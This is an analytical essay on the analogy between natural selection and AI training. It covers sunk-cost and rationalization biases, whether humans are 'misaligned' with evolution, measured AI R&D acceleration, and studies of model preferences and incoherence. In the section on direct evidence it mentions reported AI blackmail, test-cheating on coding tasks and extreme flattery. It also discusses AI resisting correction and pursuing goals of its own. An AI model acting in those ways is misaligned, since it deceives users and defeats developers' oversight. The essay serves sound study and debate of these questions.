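Selection may have left people with habits of thought, as well as drives, that no longer serve them. Yudkowsky gives a possible example in a footnote to his essay on grief. When people decide whether to continue with something, they tend to count what they have already put into it. He suggests that this habit may be an adaptation that stops them from switching plans too often, or an unfortunate by-product of the pain of waste. The grief curve doesn't show the same habit, since it follows a child's future prospects and not what the parents have already put into raising the child. He leaves the question open, which seems right, because it is easy to make up an evolutionary story for nearly any bias.

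The example of grief also shows more clearly where introspection falls short. A bereaved parent who looks inward finds love for a particular child, and there is no reason to doubt this report. But introspection would not reveal the survival rates of foragers' children. So a person can be right about a motive without having access to its origin. Yudkowsky wants to separate motives from their evolutionary origins because people who learn some evolutionary psychology tend to see ulterior motives everywhere. By that logic, he says, one could accuse a supermarket bagger of seeing the groceries correctly only in order to maximize inclusive fitness.

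The claim that brains have “hardwired support for rationalizing falsehoods” is a different matter, because it implies that people are wrong about their own reasons for believing things. Bensinger quotes it from Yudkowsky without giving evidence. The list of rewards in “Thou Art Godshatter” does suggest a mechanism, since it includes arguing persuasively as well as discovering important truths. People who enjoy winning arguments will get practice at defending whatever they have already said.

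By Symons's account, the claim that rationalization is an adaptation needs much more support than the essay gives. Our ancestors must have differed genetically in how much they rationalized, those who did it more must have left more descendants because of it, and selection must have built some mechanism specifically for it. People might instead rationalize because they are good at finding reasons in general and sometimes badly want a particular answer. The claim that rationalization is “hardwired” is a hypothesis, and the essay gives no reason to prefer it to this alternative. People almost certainly do rationalize, though, and anyone can guard against it without knowing where it comes from.

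### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers intend. Some cite humans as a precedent, arguing that selection for inclusive fitness produced a general intelligence that wants other things. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell rejects this example. He measures success by the number of gene copies and says that humans score more than 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. He adds that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of intelligent species that died out that way, and he knows of no such finds.

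A critic who writes as TekhneMakre replied that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that raise their total number of copies. Suppose a gene makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. The gene will spread to everyone, even if the species then dies out. Cannell answered that measuring success by relative frequency has absurd results too, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten, and ended up in all ten, would get a perfect score. He also argued that selection between larger groups works against such genes. The t-allele in mice gives both some support, since it spreads at its carriers' expense but selection among groups holds it back.

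They continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where they disagreed partly about who "humans" are, which Cannell takes to mean the species. In many species most individuals leave no offspring, so he regards individual failures as an expected part of the process. He argues that human brains have been reshaping the world in pursuit of their own goals for some 10,000 years, and human genes have done extremely well over that time, so any mismatch between those goals and genetic success must have had small effects. He also thinks a brain that runs on about 20 watts has to rely on rough substitutes for fitness because it could never compute fitness itself.

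TekhneMakre is talking about individual people and what they are trying to do. Few men are eager to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise children avoid having them. TekhneMakre would be revolted by a world populated entirely by copies of TekhneMakre, and suspects that others feel the same about themselves. Cannell pointed to men who go to great lengths to father children by donation, some of whom committed serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepted a few such cases but rejected Cannell's other example, Elon Musk, arguing that a man with many children who really wanted to maximize their number could still donate sperm. TekhneMakre attributes the size of the human population to technology, which gives people power to pursue whatever they want and has so far happened to produce more people. Cannell objected that by saying “so far”, TekhneMakre was assuming a future collapse that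 nobody has observed.

By the end, TekhneMakre had given up the word "misaligned" for this case because a process with no plans or preferences about the future has no goals for its products to depart from, not because of Cannell's numbers. TekhneMakre proposed "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that aims at another. Symons had made much the same point in 1990, when he wrote that there is no "fitness-maximizing track" for people to leave, because the goal exists neither in the design nor in a designer.

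The narrower term seems to settle most of the dispute. Cannell is right that humans have multiplied, but we can't tell from their numbers what any of them wanted. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* illustrates the difference with a bargain in which someone dies so that their atoms can be used for a cause. Its author would accept the bargain to advance their own values, but not to spread their genes.

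A critic writing on LessWrong in January 2026 raised a different objection to the example. Most people, the critic argues, do want a future containing many people who resemble them, which is close to what selection favors. Selection spreads heritable traits, whatever molecules carry them. An organism that filled its cells with spare copies of its DNA would waste resources and gain nothing, so people's lack of any urge to multiply DNA does not conflict with what selection favors. The critic also suspects that a stronger urge to reproduce would have left less time for the activities that led to industry, and perhaps fewer people alive today. A commenter replied that nobody could measure this, whereas anyone can see that people have more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could.

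The critic's other main argument is that no genome could reliably produce adults who want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever environment they grow up in. If the task was impossible, evolution's failure at it is weak evidence about how hard it is to give a mind a goal by other means. Symons's point about detectable features supports this argument, but the critic doesn't show that the task was impossible. The argument also explains why human goals differ from fitness rather than denying that they do. Even the critic accepts that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that aims at something else.

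Many people want children, which complicates Bensinger's contrast between a person's goals and evolution's. But wanting children is different from wanting to maximize fitness. A couple who want two children and stop after having them have achieved their goal, even though they could have spread their genes further. If they want to think more clearly about raising those children, Bensinger's advice applies to them unchanged.

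## Artificial intelligence: what the comparison predicts and what has been found

In 2015 Bensinger described Friendly AI as “a menagerie of basic mathematical and philosophical questions”, with no well-specified set of goals that a programmer could write down. AI systems were already hard to verify, and he expected many of the methods for verifying them to fail on more intelligent systems. He quoted a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who saw the task as giving AI systems utility functions that stay friendly as the systems and their circumstances change.

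That way of putting it assumes that somebody writes the AI's goals, but developers of today's leading systems mostly don't. They start with a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and train it by gradient descent, repeatedly changing the numbers in the direction that reduces the network's error. Nobody designs the mechanisms that training produces. AI has therefore become more like a product of natural selection than it was when Bensinger wrote, and two of Yudkowsky's predictions, about how AI will improve and what goals it will have, are now easier to check.

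### Self-improvement

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky distinguishes an optimization process from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, whose anatomy is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction behind it, but cats do not improve selection. Genes have changed the process itself only a few times, as when sexual recombination evolved, and biologists divide the history of life around such events.

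He thinks human invention has a similar limit. Each discovery helps people make more, but it doesn't redesign their brains. He writes that the first person to invent Bayes's theorem “did not become a Bayesian”. Writing and science improved how people use their brains, which are still much like those of the first farmers.

An AI that could redesign itself completely would remove this limit, because it could improve every part of itself that searches for improvements. The laws of physics would still be fixed, but they do none of the optimizing.

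To see why this matters, suppose an AI's ability A grows at a rate of k × A^p, where k is a constant. If p is 0, greater ability doesn't speed up growth, and A rises steadily. If p is 1, A doubles at regular intervals. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which gives an intelligence explosion. If p is between 0 and 1, the AI still speeds up its own development, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

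Critics of the idea expect steeply diminishing returns, with each further improvement of the same size requiring exponentially more work. Yudkowsky answers that selection pressure on the human lineage stayed about constant, and that later improvements in the brain do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. This is fairly weak evidence about AI research, which could run out of easy improvements even if brain evolution did not. Yudkowsky calls the argument “mere analogic reasoning”, good at best for qualitative predictions.

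The first measurements from AI companies are mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found “no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D”. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved.

On November 29, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than Yudkowsky meant by it. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

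The two statements can both be true, because AI may do a lot of the work without changing the overall pace if something else, such as computing power or human decisions, limits the research. Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with a faster launch schedule, and Google did release four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. But the models differ in how they balance speed and depth, so these releases don't show that the best model was improving faster.

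The evidence of a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, progress without the additional help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

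The estimate of twice the earlier pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. The team saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this because the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the company's public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise unchanged progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

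If METR is right, Yudkowsky was right that AI could start to improve the process that produces it, but he described the early stages badly. He wrote that a weak AI would fail to improve itself, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Today's systems cannot completely redesign themselves either, but they seem to help a great deal when they work alongside human researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly. This evidence does not settle whether p is above or below 1, because that would take measurements of several doublings and METR has estimated only one change of pace.

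### Does training for a goal produce a system that wants it?

Yudkowsky bases his other prediction on drives that natural selection gave humans, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, which contraception lets people satisfy without having children. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, apply it to AI in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe three points where an AI can depart from its developers' wishes. The training may reward something other than what the developers imagine. The AI may develop preferences that differ from what the training rewards. Once it has more power, it may then satisfy those preferences in unexpected ways, much as people invented ice cream.

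They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be “practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own”. The human example supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants other things, but one example can't show how often the result would be unacceptable.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the example compares the wrong processes. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and its built-in rewards, and each person then learned particular desires and habits over a lifetime. Gradient descent changes the trained network directly, so its closest human counterpart is learning within one life.

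Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same objection to the book. They argue that a genome contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life, so selection can influence motives only coarsely. They compare evolution to someone who trains a program that then trains a network. It would not be surprising if the network turned out oddly, and this would reveal little about what happens when someone trains the network directly. As an example, they say that a person raised in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely grow up to agree.

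This objection seriously weakens the analogy, because it removes the main reason to expect AI training to fail the way evolution did. But it doesn't show that training will succeed. A child who absorbs a rule about lending already has a human brain, with evolved dispositions to care what other people think. A neural network starts without those dispositions, and copying what people say about a rule may not be enough to make it care about the rule.

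The fullest exchange on the subject is Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between Doomimir, who defends the comparison with evolution, and Simplicia, who attacks it. Doomimir accepts that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but he still relies on evolution because it is the only known case of an optimization process producing a general intelligence, and fitness is not among that intelligence's motives.

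Simplicia answers that developers can give far more detailed feedback than evolution could. Selection acted only on which genes spread, so the motives that emerged depended on many accidents of the ancestral environment. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from billions of examples of what it should produce. The simplest network that fits them all probably just predicts text, with no hidden wish for text that is easy to predict. She also cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Researchers who examined the network's insides found that it had learned a real method for adding.

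Doomimir accepts the arithmetic but doubts that we can learn much about motives from it. Developers then train language models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, often based on people's approval. He argues that a system trained this way will look good to people whatever its motives. Simplicia replies that reinforcement learning only steers a model that has already learned to imitate humans, and that developers often penalize large departures from that model's behavior. Her reply has weakened since 2024, because developers now use much more computing power for reinforcement learning, especially on coding and other tasks with checkable answers.

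The two characters' views are closer than they sound, because both accept that a training process has predictable effects on motives. Simplicia thinks an observer of early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees, and says a sane observer could also predict what today's language models will end up caring about, which he thinks is not helpfulness. The two disagree about whether AI researchers can yet predict the effects of training well enough to choose the right process.

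### Selective breeding as a better comparison

Breeders choose which animals reproduce, much as developers choose what to reward. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development resembles the domestication of animals more than blind natural selection, and so gives less reason to expect selfish or domineering machines. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia points to the loyal dogs and meaty livestock that breeding has produced. She expects that if people bred dogs for intelligence as well as friendliness, the dogs would still be roughly friendly when they began to outthink their owners.

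Doomimir's counterexample is a chicken farm. If a farmer breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop, some of those hens will be bullies that stop their neighbors from laying. He also mentions insects that turned to cannibalism when people selected for small populations, although the beetle experiments support this less neatly than he suggests. The hens are the better example, and there is a known remedy for the bullying. The geneticist William Muir bred productive and much calmer hens by selecting whole cages instead of individual birds.

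Breeding therefore gives some reason for confidence in training, provided that developers reward the right thing and notice when they have not. But it is also an imperfect guide, because breeders work mostly with traits that a species already has, while training builds a network's abilities almost from nothing. An AI system might also understand how it is being trained, whereas animals do not understand the breeding program.

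How much this matters depends partly on how accurately developers have to specify an AI's goals. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires specifying 100 bits of them, which on Yudkowsky's measure means hitting a target that covers about one part in 10^30 of the possibilities. Progress at making models act more like people might supply a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects that developers have more room for error. She compares the task to reconstructing a lost Shakespeare play, and doubts that getting some of the words wrong would matter much. Neither can measure how much accuracy is needed, so his figure and her larger margin for error are both assumptions.

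### The demand for direct evidence

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain that the book's fourth chapter offers stories in place of research. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for an actual unfriendly superintelligence. This seems a fair request.

The book's online appendix lists six kinds of misbehavior in real models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extreme flattery by ChatGPT after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are distinctly human, and rare.

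Both sides make too much of the word “alien”. A reader of the essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be dangerous too. The cheating is relevant instead because a model that learns to pass tests without solving the problem may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, while its developers wanted something else. This gap between what developers want and what training rewards is the first of the chapter's three, and it clearly exists. The second gap, between what training rewards and what a model wants, is much harder to establish because nobody can read a model's wants directly.

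Friendly behavior raises the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it reveals little about a model's motives, because developers trained the model until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anybody: a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence. But the coworker has not been through a long process that rewarded looking generous. Good behavior in training is therefore weak evidence about a model's motives. Barnett and colleagues are right, however, to count good behavior in the many situations that training did not cover, which is better evidence.

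Yudkowsky and Soares disagree most sharply with Barnett and colleagues about how much time developers will have to find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers must find their safety methods while AI is too weak to resist correction, and that those methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between. They compare AI at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world either. Developers could find and fix problems at each stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The pace of progress matters to this disagreement because doubling it would halve the time available at each stage.

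### Do present systems behave as optimizers?

Both sides of this argument talk about what an AI “wants”, which presupposes fairly stable preferences. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested for them in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these to the choices with the formula

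chance of preferring x to y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fits well if a model ranks the outcomes consistently, and badly if it answers at random or goes in circles.

The preferences of larger models fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1%. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the preferences are not just a product of one question format, though the utilities leave many choices unexplained.

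The method forces a model to choose even if it has no preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that a model's answers can change considerably depending on how researchers present the questions, for instance whether they offer a neutral answer. Even consistent answers wouldn't show that a model pursues a goal, because it could learn a coherent set of opinions from human writing and never act on them.

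Alexander Hägele and colleagues looked at actions as well as answers in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They asked whether models fail systematically, as a system with the wrong goal would, or incoherently. Their measure divides a model's error into bias, the part that repeats each time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two models each miss it by 3 on every attempt. The first always answers 13, so it has a squared bias of 9, no variance and an incoherence of 0. The second answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, so its average answer is right, but it has a variance of 9 and an incoherence of 1.

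The researchers applied this to science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. In every task and model they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned and acted. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but were sometimes less coherent on hard ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer step by step, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

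That forecast goes further than the measure can support. Incoherence is variance's share of the error, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the total error drops from 10 to 3, but incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. The measure also compares behavior with the correct answer, not with any aim the model might have, so a model that pursued an unwanted goal by a different route each time could look incoherent. The models tested also date from 2025, and current ones can complete much longer tasks.

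Together, the two studies found that larger models state more consistent preferences but that their failures on long tasks are still erratic. Both results are compatible with a model being an optimizer in Yudkowsky's sense, which depends on the outcomes a system reaches. Someone who gives a coding agent a day's work can often predict that the finished program will pass its tests without being able to predict the code, just as an ordinary chess player can predict losing to Stockfish without being able to predict its moves. In that sense, today's agents are optimizers for many of the tasks people give them. The fourth chapter's prediction also requires them to steer toward goals of their own from one task to the next, and there is much less evidence that they do.
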